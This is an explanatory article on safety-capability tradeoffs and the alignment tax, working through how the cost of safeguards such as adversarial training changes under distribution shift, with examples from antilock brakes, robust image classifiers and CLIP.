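# Safety-capability tradeoffs in ordinary conditions and under distribution shift

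## What a safety-capability tradeoff is and how it could change with conditions

A safety-capability tradeoff arises when a measure that makes an AI system safer also makes it worse at its legitimate work. A chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse some harmless ones, and a warehouse robot that stops whenever a person comes near will move fewer boxes. Developers usually test for such losses on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems that mostly resemble the conditions they built the system for. The losses on these benchmarks are often small. One hypothesis is that they are small only because the conditions are ordinary, and that the same safety measure would reduce performance far more in an emergency or on unfamiliar inputs. If so, a small loss on a benchmark would be a poor guide to the loss in novel, high-stakes settings, where people want safety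 most.

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to make a system safer, such as a bank's fraud filter that blocks suspicious-looking card payments. In AI, a safeguard may be a rule, a filter, a call for human help or a training method such as *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it resistant to them. Another kind of safeguard is a *shield*, which checks actions while the system is running and blocks or replaces those it predicts to be unsafe.

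A safeguard's *capability cost* is how much worse the system does its legitimate task with the safeguard than without it, in the same conditions. For the filter, this is the genuine payments that fail because of it. (The language-model version is *over-refusal*, which means turning down a harmless request.) The *safety gain* is the harm or risk that the safeguard removes in those conditions, which for the filter is the fraud it stops. The *exchange rate* is the cost divided by the gain, so if the filter blocks two genuine payments for every fraudulent one, the exchange rate is two. A tradeoff is *steep* when the exchange rate is high.

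Now suppose the cardholder flies to Peru. The filter learned from years of purchases near home, so a hotel deposit in Lima looks like theft. It might now block thirty genuine payments for each fraud it stops, instead of two. The trip is a *distribution shift*, a change in the inputs or situations a system meets, compared with those it met in training or testing. Under *ordinary conditions*, the inputs are like the earlier ones. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a shift as a difference in the joint probability P(X, Y) between the training setting and the test setting, where X is the input and Y the correct answer. Its example is a classifier that learns chairs and bicycles from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. *Steepening* is a rise in the exchange rate under a distribution shift. It can happen because more capability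 is lost, less safety is gained, or both.

### The alignment tax

In AI safety, the capability given up for safety is usually called the *alignment tax*, or safety tax. The idea is a little older than the name and began as a claim about development time. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that a careful project to build an advanced, aligned AI would take at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner. He listed several requirements that normally add that much time to any engineering project. One was reliable behaviour in new situations that nobody can test in advance, which is close to the problem of distribution shift.

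Wiktionary's earliest citation for *alignment tax* is a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured this gap in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* by running the same tests with and without a prompt that steered the model towards good behaviour. Large models lost little or no performance with the prompt. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated three kinds of tax: lost performance, development effort, and delay before release. Only lost performance is a loss of capability in the sense used here.

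*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the performance tax as a formula:

tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

Here θ_pre is the model before safety training, θ_safe is the model afterwards, and Φ is the score on a set of test problems D. The tax for the same two models can differ with a different D, so a claim like "this method has a tax of two points" is incomplete without the name of the test.

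### Four claims that can come apart

The hypothesis bundles together four claims:

1. The safeguard costs little in ordinary conditions.
2. Its capability cost grows under distribution shift.
3. Its safety gain shrinks under distribution shift.
4. The same cost matters more in the new conditions, because more is at stake.

Any of these can be true without the others. If thieves change their methods, the fraud filter may catch fewer thefts while still blocking the same number of genuine payments, so the safety gain shrinks but the capability loss stays the same. If a safeguard greatly reduces capability in all conditions, that is a problem for its users, but one they can see in benchmark results.

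Unlike the other claims, the claim about stakes depends on a value judgment. A blocked payment is a nuisance at the supermarket and much worse at a hospital abroad, even if the filter errs equally often in both places. Measuring error rates cannot tell us how much worse it is. But if a failed payment matters more abroad, a theft probably does too, and then the filter's benefit should be given more weight along with its harm. Higher stakes alone therefore do not show that a safeguard does more harm than good.

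A safety-capability tradeoff compares the safety gained with the capability lost, so a study that reports only lost capability measures half of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, notes that studies of the alignment tax measure several different things. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

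### The four-cell comparison

Suppose a safeguard takes a classifier's accuracy from 90 to 88 percent in ordinary conditions, and from 60 to 50 percent under shift.

| Accuracy (percent) | Ordinary conditions | Under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 90 | 60 |
| With the safeguard | 88 | 50 |
| Capability cost (points) | 2 | 10 |

The safeguard lowers accuracy by 2 points in ordinary conditions and by 10 under shift. Someone who tested only the protected classifier would see accuracy fall from 88 to 50 and might blame the safeguard for all 38 points. But the classifier loses 30 points under shift even without a safeguard, because the new inputs are harder for it. The safeguard accounts for the other 8. Separating the two effects requires the top row of the table, the *unprotected baseline*, which is the same system without the safeguard. A drop in accuracy under shift is not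 by itself a tradeoff. If the protected classifier had scored 58 under shift, its accuracy would still have dropped by 30 points, but the safeguard would have lowered accuracy by the same 2 points in both conditions.

Medical trials that test two treatments at once have the same layout. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* starts with the result for both treatments, subtracts the result for each one alone, and adds back the result for neither. Replacing the treatments with the safeguard and the shift gives 50 − 88 − 60 + 90 = −8, the same 8 points as before. A result of zero would mean that the safeguard lowers the score by the same number of points in both conditions.

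Harm must also be measured with and without the safeguard, both in ordinary conditions and under shift. Suppose the safeguard cuts the rate of successful attacks by 10 points in ordinary conditions and by 5 under shift, while the capability loss grows from 2 points to 10. The exchange rate, or capability lost per point of safety gained, then rises from 0.2 (2/10) to 2 (10/5). It rises tenfold because the capability loss is five times as large and the safety gain is half as large. If the safety gain had instead risen to 50 points under shift, the exchange rate would have stayed at 0.2 despite the larger capability loss.

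Antilock brakes are a real example of a safety-capability tradeoff that depends on conditions. They stop the wheels from locking in a hard stop, so that the driver can still steer. Safety here means keeping control of the car, and capability means stopping in a short distance. Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott (1999), in *A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation*, fitted nine vehicles with a switch that turned the antilock system off, and had one professional driver brake them on a range of surfaces. Where one side of the lane was more slippery than the other, every vehicle spun out of its lane with the system off and the pedal hard down, but the driver kept control of all of them with the system on. On dry concrete, all nine vehicles also stopped shorter with the system on, so there was no tradeoff. On loose gravel, all nine stopped shorter with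 it off, and antilock stops were 27.2 percent longer on average. Locked wheels slow a car more on gravel because they plough into it, but wheels have to keep rolling for the driver to steer.

The system's effect on stopping distance therefore changed sign with the surface, though the size of the change is less certain than it looks. With the system off, the driver eased the pedal on concrete to get the shortest stop he could control, because full-pedal stops would have worn out the tyres, but he stamped on it on gravel. The baseline therefore differs between surfaces, and the comparison partly reflects braking technique. The gain in control on a test track may also overstate the safety benefit on the road. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, later found in crash data for 1995 to 2007 that antilock brakes had close to zero net effect on involvement in fatal crashes.

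Safety measures are harder to switch off cleanly in language models. Researchers can delete a prompt, as Askell and colleagues did, but to undo training they have to go back to an earlier copy of the model, which may differ in more than safety. Leike points out that a raw pretrained model is awkward to use because it has not been trained to help anyone. Compared with it, a model trained both to help and to refuse can show a negative tax, because the benefit of the helpfulness training hides any loss from the refusals.

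### Points against percentages

Even with exact accuracy figures, whether a tradeoff changes under shift can depend on how the loss is measured. If a safeguard lowers accuracy from 90 to 81 percent in ordinary conditions and from 60 to 54 percent under shift, the loss is smaller under shift in percentage points (6 rather than 9), but in both cases it is 10 percent of the accuracy without the safeguard.

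| Cost of the safeguard | Ordinary conditions (90 to 81) | Under shift (60 to 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Points of accuracy lost | 9 | 6 |
| Share of correct answers lost | 10% | 10% |
| Increase in errors | 90% | 15% |

The accuracy loss from the safeguard shrinks under shift when measured in points, stays the same as a share of correct answers, and falls sharply as a percentage increase in errors. With slightly different numbers, the scales can point in opposite directions. A drop from 60 to 52 would be smaller than a drop from 90 to 81 in points (8 against 9) but larger in percent (13.3 against 10). This problem is well known in epidemiology. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, warns that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale of measurement. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that if two factors both affect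 an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the two usual scales, differences or ratios. This is a reason to be careful with the hypothesis, because if a safeguard and a shift both lower accuracy, there will always be a scale on which the shift changes the safeguard's effect.

Which scale to use depends on the purpose. *Annual Research Review* reports general agreement that differences suit public health, where the number of people affected is what counts, and argues for ratios when the interest is in mechanism. Similarly, a hospital deciding whether to install a safeguard needs to know how many extra mistakes to expect, which it can work out from the loss in percentage points. Percentages are more informative about how the safeguard works. A safeguard that discarded one in ten correct answers at random, regardless of the shift, would lower accuracy from 90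 to 81 and from 60 to 54, a 10 percent loss in both cases. In the earlier example, where accuracy falls from 90 to 88 and from 60 to 50, the tradeoff steepens on every scale. The loss rises from 2 to 10 points and from 2.2 to 16.7 percent of correct answers, while the increase in errors grows only slightly, from 20 to 25 percent.

### Average cost against slope

Comparing a system with a safeguard on and off gives the average tradeoff, which is the total capability lost divided by the total safety gained. Strictly speaking, "steep" describes the slope, which is how much capability we lose for the next small gain in safety. Measuring the slope requires testing the same safeguard at several strengths, such as a fraud filter at five sensitivity settings.

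The two can differ a lot. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, derives a curve for the best available bargains, on the assumption that a model represents safety and each capability as a direction in the space of its internal activations. Training may move the activations by a limited amount B. For a capability change ΔC, the largest possible safety gain ΔS is then

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

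where α is the angle between the two directions. At a right angle the bargains between pure capability and pure safety lie on a quarter circle. Set B to 1 and begin at the end where the whole budget goes into capability. The first 0.6 units of safety cost 0.2 units of capability (here an improvement forgone, not a fall below the original model). The next 0.2 units of safety cost another 0.2, and the last 0.2 cost 0.6. Averaged over the whole curve, safety costs one for one, but the rate along the way runs from a third to three, and to more than that near the very end.

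This matters for the hypothesis because an operator who strengthens a safeguard in an emergency will lose more capability for each further gain in safety, even if the emergency has not changed the tradeoff curve. Steepening under shift means that the same safeguard, at the same strength, now loses more capability for each gain in safety. A fair four-cell comparison therefore has to hold the strength fixed.

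Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) recommends a similar way of thinking about dangerous technologies in general. He treats the safety tax as a function of a technology's power, with a separate curve for each level of risk that people will tolerate. He roughly ranks the factors that make coordination on safety hard, and puts the tax's peak height first. If conditions vary instead of power, the equivalent worry is a safeguard that reduces capability only slightly on average but much more in some conditions.

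### When the mix of inputs changes, and when the inputs are new

Many safeguards do nothing most of the time. A filter lets nearly every payment through, and a shield steps in only when it predicts danger. For safeguards like these, average cost follows a simple formula:

average cost = share of inputs on which the safeguard acts × loss on those inputs

If a safeguard acts on 0.1 percent of inputs and halves performance on them, the average loss is 0.05 percent. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that is half a question, too little to notice. If conditions change so that 80 percent of inputs trigger the safeguard, the average loss rises to 40 percent, even though the loss on each affected input is still one half.

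The same arithmetic appears in arguments that safety can add little to total cost. Ozzie Gooen's *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) proposes reserving very expensive precautions for the few actions that could end in catastrophe. Making 0.1 percent of actions a hundred times as expensive adds only about 10 percent to the total. That figure is correct for that mix of actions, but if critical actions made up 80 percent of the work, the total would be about 80 times the normal cost. In a similar example from Leike, a model needs four attempts instead of one on a tenth of its tasks. He puts the tax at 40 percent, but it should be 30 percent because only three of the four attempts are extra.

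The formula assumes that the safeguard reduces capability only where it acts. That assumption fails when training alters the whole model. The average loss is then found by multiplying each kind of input's share by the loss on that kind, and adding the results. Young's theory also implies that these losses will differ, because each capability lies at its own angle to safety. In *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, Bulbulia (2024) makes the general point for the human sciences that an average effect has no meaning unless the population is specified.

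Whether the new average can be calculated in advance depends on the kind of shift. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, distinguishes two kinds. In a *subpopulation shift*, the system receives the same kinds of input as in training but in different proportions, as when a bank's customers all go on holiday in the same week. In *domain generalization*, the test inputs are of kinds absent from training, such as satellite images of a new region.

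A change in proportions is the easier case, because researchers who have measured the loss on each kind of input can put the new shares into the formula. Liu and colleagues describe the standard tool, importance reweighting, which weights each old example by the ratio of its probability in the new setting to its probability in the old one. An input of a new kind had zero probability in the old setting, so its weight would require dividing by zero. Reweighting old data doesn't help in that case, and researchers have to run the four cells again on the new inputs. Real shifts often combine both kinds of change, and *WILDS* includes datasets that do. It typically scores a model by its worst domain, because a model can do well on average and still fail in one domain.

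## Image classifiers trained against tampered images, tested on unfamiliar backgrounds

Image classifiers suit the four-cell comparison because researchers can train the same network with and without a safeguard, then test both versions on a new kind of photograph. The safeguard here is adversarial training, and the harm it addresses is tampering. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) that an attacker can take almost any picture a neural network labels correctly and find a change that makes the network mislabel it but is too slight for people to notice. Random noise has to be much stronger to cause the same error.

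Researchers limit the size of the attacker's change to ε, as measured by a *norm*. Under the l-infinity norm, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than ε, but the attacker may alter every pixel. Under the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

Adversarial training solves two nested problems:

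min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the tampering, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is. For each batch of training pictures, the program searches for the tampering that raises the loss most, usually by taking a few small steps in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the tampered pictures. Developers can train a network this way from scratch or fine-tune one that is already trained, such as the vision model CLIP. This training lowers capability, measured by *clean accuracy* (accuracy on untouched pictures), and raises safety, measured by *robust accuracy* (accuracy under attack).

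### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate on clean inputs and robust to attack. In their example, one feature of the input agrees with the correct class 95 percent of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A classifier that averages the weak features can be more than 99 percent accurate, but an attacker can shift each of them by a tiny amount so that together they indicate the wrong class. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier that gets 99 percent of clean inputs right gets at most 19 percent right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 percent right with or without an attack. More training data would not remove the tradeoff,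 because it comes from the data distribution itself.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies within ε of a point where its answer changes, close enough for an attacker to push across. Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring segment, so its robust error is 100 percent. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. The TRADES training method lets developers choose the tradeoff by setting how much weight to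 put on each kind of error.

Two papers from 2020 argued that real pictures are not like these examples. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes are. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, even the closest two training pictures from different classes are about seven times as far apart as the usual attack budget (0.212 against 0.031, where colour values run from 0 to 1). The paper also proved that when classes are at least twice the budget apart, some classifier makes no mistakes with or without an attack. It attributed the tradeoff to training methods, which produce classifiers that generalise poorly from training pictures to new ones.

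In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) attribute the tradeoff to limited data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they added labelled images. (More data does not always narrow the gap. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when images were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits, but lowered it as they added more.) Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues proposed robust self-training, which uses extra unlabelled images to keep the robust model's predictions close to an ordinary model's. They proved that this removes the tradeoff in a simple linear setting. On CIFAR-10, it lowered both clean and robust error compared with plain adversarial training.

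The two sides are compatible, because a perfect classifier for photographs may well exist even if no known method can find it, and none has so far.

### The cost in 2026

Papers on robust models seldom report how an undefended model would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that baseline for 186 adversarially trained models on a public leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The most robust model for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, gets 78.8 percent right on clean images and 62.1 percent under attack. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 gets 93.6 percent right on clean images and 75.3 percent under attack.

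On ImageNet, robust networks lose an average of 8.5 points of clean accuracy compared with undefended networks of the same design. On the three CIFAR tests, the average loss ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points. About half of the 184 comparisons, all on CIFAR, use a related design because nobody has published an undefended score for the exact one. Only two robust models beat their baseline, each by 0.4 points. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models has still risen, from 62.6 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those published in 2024. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its new training method with nine others from the previous five years.

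The tradeoff can be much steeper than these averages. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that when ReBAT, a leading method, trained a small CIFAR-10 network against a stronger attacker, clean accuracy fell from 82.1 to 77.6 percent while robust accuracy rose only from 50.7 to 50.9 percent. That is a loss of more than 20 points of capability for each point of safety gained. These figures come from the best point during training, and the ratio at the end of training was about 8 to 1.

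Strong adversarial training noticeably lowers an image classifier's accuracy in ordinary conditions, though mild versions may lower it only slightly. In either case, the effect on accuracy under distribution shift is a separate question.

### Twenty robust networks and their backgrounds

Photographs of cows usually have grass in them. A classifier can use the grass to identify cows, which works until it is shown a cow on a beach. Researchers call the cow's own appearance a *core* feature and the grass a *spurious* one, because grass is correlated with the label but doesn't determine it. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) asked whether adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious features.

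The study used two standard networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, in versions that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Each network had ten such versions, five trained with the l2 norm and five with the l-infinity norm, at increasing attack budgets. An ordinarily trained copy of each network served as the baseline. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on untampered images by widely varying amounts. The standard ResNet50 classifies 75.8 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 74.1 percent for the mildest l2 version and 56.1 percent for the strongest.

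The first comparison used two kinds of shift. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage, which affects both object and background. ObjectNet contains photographs that paid workers took of household objects in their own homes, in unusual places and from unusual angles. Robust and standard models lost roughly the same share of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C, but robust models lost a larger share than standard ones on ObjectNet.

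On ImageNet-C, adversarial training reduced correct answers by about the same proportion as on the original images, which is a smaller drop in percentage points. On ObjectNet, the proportional drop is larger, but the drop in percentage points is not necessarily larger, because standard models also do much worse there and have fewer correct answers to lose. ObjectNet also changes the viewing angle, so the extra loss may not be due to backgrounds alone.

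ImageNet-9 isolates the effect of the background better. It contains ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad classes, with the objects cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds. In one set, the new background comes from another picture of the same class, so a dog might appear on the background of another dog picture. In the other set, the background comes from a picture of a randomly chosen class. The *background gap* is the difference in accuracy between the two sets.

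Replacing matching backgrounds with random ones reduced correct answers by 9.7 percent for the standard ResNet50 and by 18.9 percent for the version with the strongest l2 adversarial training. The standard model therefore kept 90.3 percent of its correct answers and the robust one 81.1 percent. This lowered the robust model's accuracy relative to the standard model's by about a tenth (81.1/90.3 is 0.90), in addition to any accuracy lost to adversarial training with matching backgrounds.

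The gap in percentage points was also larger than the standard network's for nine of the ten l2 models, so the capability loss grew on that scale too. The result was much weaker for the l-infinity models, with only five of the ten showing a larger gap.

Waterbirds, a third test, consists of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95 percent of the birds appear in their usual habitat, compared with half in the test images. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network for this task. All ten l2 models lost more accuracy than the standard network when birds appeared outside their usual habitat, but only six of the ten l-infinity models did.

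| Models with a larger drop than the standard network | l2 training | l-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, wrong habitat | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The ResNet50 with the 18.9 percent drop is a poor example of a hidden loss, since its ImageNet score had also fallen by almost 20 points. The drop also tended to grow with the attack budget, so the models that lost little on ImageNet generally lost less from the change of background.

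Another possible explanation is that robust models rely on backgrounds because they are less accurate. *Corner Cases* (2025) summarises earlier ImageNet-9 research which found that more accurate models generally rely less on backgrounds. Comparing models with similar ImageNet accuracy, such as the standard ResNet18 (69.8 percent) and the ResNet50 with medium l2 training (70.4 percent), would help test this. But low accuracy cannot fully explain the results, because the l2 and l-infinity versions have similar ImageNet accuracy at each of the five budgets, yet the l2 versions depend on backgrounds more consistently.

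### Why the norm matters

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference between norms with a linear model, which predicts a number Y by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Their Theorem 1 gives the average squared error under the worst attack, when the features follow a normal distribution:

loss = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here σ² is the squared error without an attack, c₁ is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − c₁², or about 0.36. The last term contains the size of the weights θ, measured in a norm q, because an attacker can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q. The norm q depends on the attacker's norm p through 1/p + 1/q = 1. For l2 attacks it is also the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. For l-infinity attacks it is the l1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values.

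Suppose a model has two features, the object and the background. The target Y equals the object feature exactly, and in training the background feature always equals it too. Both features have a variance of 1. The weights (1, 0), which use only the object, then predict Y perfectly, and so do the weights (0.5, 0.5), which use both equally. When there is no ordinary error, the loss under attack is ε² times the squared size of the weights.

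For l2 attacks, the size of (1, 0) is 1 and the size of (0.5, 0.5) is √0.5, or 0.71. An attacker with budget ε can move the prediction by ε against (1, 0) by changing only the object feature, but by only 0.71ε against (0.5, 0.5), because the change has to be divided between two features. Splitting the weight equally therefore halves the loss under attack without increasing the loss in ordinary conditions, and it is the best possible choice for any budget below about 1.1.

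Now the background varies independently of the object, still with a variance of 1. The weights (1, 0) still predict perfectly. The weights (0.5, 0.5) are off by half the difference between the two features, so their average squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

| Average squared error, no attack | Background copies the object | Background independent |
|---|---|---|
| Object only (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Equal split (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
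| Cost of the safeguard | 0 | 0.5 |

This is the hypothesis in its purest form, with a cost of zero on any ordinary test and a substantial one after the shift. (With a perfect copy, ordinary training has no reason to choose (1, 0) over (0.5, 0.5) either. If the copy is slightly imperfect, (1, 0) becomes the only choice without error, and ordinary training will find it.)

Against l-infinity attacks, splitting the weight between the two features no longer helps. Both sets of weights have an l1 size of 1, and the attacker can move every feature by the full ε, so adding a second feature does not weaken the attack. Using the background feature helps again if it is on a larger scale. If it is always three times the object feature, the weights (0, 1/3) predict perfectly with an l1 size of only 1/3, so l-infinity training puts all the weight on the background. When the background becomes independent,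 the squared error rises to 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from always guessing the average.

Scale may also explain a mixed result with real photographs. Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background and compared how much each hurt accuracy. With l2 training, networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the background as the allowed perturbation grew, in tasks with both ten and a thousand classes. With l-infinity training, this happened only in the ten-class task. They conjecture that with a thousand classes, a smaller change can make one background resemble another, so backgrounds give less protection against an attacker.

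The theorem covers only linear models with unlimited data, and it assumes that each feature belongs to either the object or the background, whereas a colour, for instance, may belong to both. It also does not explain why some of the l-infinity models relied on backgrounds *less* than the standard network did, as happened with a wider version of ResNet50.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible reason. They studied linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature, and varied how strongly the spurious feature correlated with the label and how easily each feature separated the classes. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn, training on data tampered with under either norm reduced accuracy after the correlation broke. When the correlation was moderate, training with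 l-infinity tampering often increased accuracy after the shift, and it could do so even when the correlation was strong if the core feature was easier to learn. Their experiments used only artificial data, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real photographs are.

The accuracy lost to adversarial training stayed in proportion under blur and noise, but it grew for nearly all the l2 models and about half of the l-infinity models when the link between object and background was broken. Distribution shift therefore does not by itself increase the loss.

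### Does the protection carry over?

These background tests measure only the loss of capability, but protection against attacks may also shrink under shift. In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that reddish pictures mostly belonged to five of the classes and greenish ones to the other five. Ordinarily trained networks withstood attacks better when the tint was a more reliable clue to the class. The networks were tested on pictures with the same tint, so protection that depends on such a clue might disappear without it.

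Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, measured clean and robust accuracy in all four cells. They trained ResNet50 networks on pictures from several domains and tested them on a domain the networks had never seen. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In CAMELYON17, the network has to spot tumours in tissue images from different hospitals. The safeguard was training on an equal mix of clean and tampered pictures, with the tampering limited to a small l-infinity budget of 2/255.

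Without the safeguard, robust accuracy was below 2 percent everywhere. With it, PACS networks got 76 percent right under attack in familiar domains and 57 percent in a new one. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over to new domains, and much of it does. They also found that training with TRADES, which gave more robustness in the familiar domains, gave more in the new ones as well. Their scores give these costs and gains, in points, and these exchange rates:

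| Familiar → new domain | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 1.9 → 5.0 | 74.4 → 56.4 | 0.025 → 0.088 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 5.0 → 6.7 | 52.3 → 34.0 | 0.096 → 0.197 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 4.6 → 5.4 | 58.8 → 47.1 | 0.079 → 0.115 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 15.1 → 16.6 | 52.9 → 4.0 | 0.29 → 4.2 |
| CAMELYON17 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 82.9 → 60.9 | 0.026 → 0.035 |

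The tradeoff steepens in all five datasets, mainly because the safety gain shrinks. The capability loss grows most clearly for PACS. For VLCS and TerraIncognita, it grows by less than the typical variation between training runs, and for the hospital images it doesn't grow.

Some loss of protection is inevitable, because a network that misclassifies a clean picture will seldom classify it correctly under attack. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly adjusts for this. For PACS networks, this ratio fell modestly, from about 82 percent in familiar domains to 75 percent in a new one. In the unseen hospital, it fell from 87 to 67 percent.

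For the wildlife cameras, it fell from 74 to 14 percent. At new locations, the safeguard gave almost no protection but still lowered accuracy on untampered images by about 17 points.

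## Protecting the CLIP vision model: the cost on ImageNet and on other datasets

The classifiers in the previous section choose from a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can sort images into any categories its user writes down. It has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption would get similar embeddings. To sort pets by breed, a user writes "A photo of a beagle", "A photo of a pug" and so on, and CLIP picks the text whose embedding best matches the image's:

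predicted class = the k with the highest cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k))

Here φ(x) is the embedding of image x, ψ(t_k) is the embedding of the text for class k, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes. An attacker can reduce CLIP's accuracy to zero by changing each colour value in the images by at most 2/255.

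### Two ways to protect CLIP

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced a defence called TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It fine-tunes the image encoder by adversarial training on ImageNet pictures and leaves the text encoder alone. The loss is

L = −log( e^(f_y) / Σ_k e^(f_k) )

Here f_k is the similarity between the tampered picture and the text for class k, and y is the correct class. Accuracy under attack rose by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

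The sum in the formula covers only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so training can damage distinctions that aren't needed to tell those classes apart. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates. "Sports car" lies along the first and "minivan" along the second, while the third separates makes of car, for which ImageNet has no classes. A Ferrari has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6) and a Porsche (0.8, 0, −0.6). Training can lower the loss by shrinking the third coordinate to zero, because both pictures then match "sports car" perfectly. This doesn't lower ImageNet accuracy, but the encoder can no longer tell a Ferrari from a Porsche.

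Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out this problem and a second one. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so TeCoA can change lengths arbitrarily, which matters for other software that uses the embeddings directly. Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or texts. It minimises

L = max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖²

where z is the tampered picture and φ_org is the original encoder. The tampered picture's embedding has to stay close to the one that the original CLIP gave the clean picture. In the car example, shrinking the third coordinate from 0.6 to 0 would add 0.36 to this loss.

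Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that if an image's embedding moves by a distance d, its similarity to any text changes by at most 2d divided by the embedding's original length. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 1, its similarity to "Porsche" or any other text changes by at most 0.2. But FARE still trains on ImageNet's pictures, so the training doesn't directly limit how far the embeddings of very different pictures move.

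### ImageNet against 13 other datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with both methods at two strengths. They then tested the models on ImageNet and on 13 other datasets, which include car models, flowers, sketches and satellite images. These are the accuracies in percent, with attacks of size 2/255:

| Model (training strength) | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, 13 others | Attacked, ImageNet | Attacked, 13 others |
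|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 43.6 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 54.2 | 60.6 | 42.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 43.1 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 61.1 | 52.4 | 45.9 |

TeCoA raises clean accuracy on ImageNet, by 5.3 points for the weaker version and 0.3 for the stronger. On the other datasets, it lowers clean accuracy by 13.1 and 18.9 points, and it protects less well than on ImageNet. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would choose the weaker TeCoA model, which has the best scores there with and without an attack. On the other datasets, the weaker FARE model protects almost as well as that model and loses less than half as much clean accuracy.

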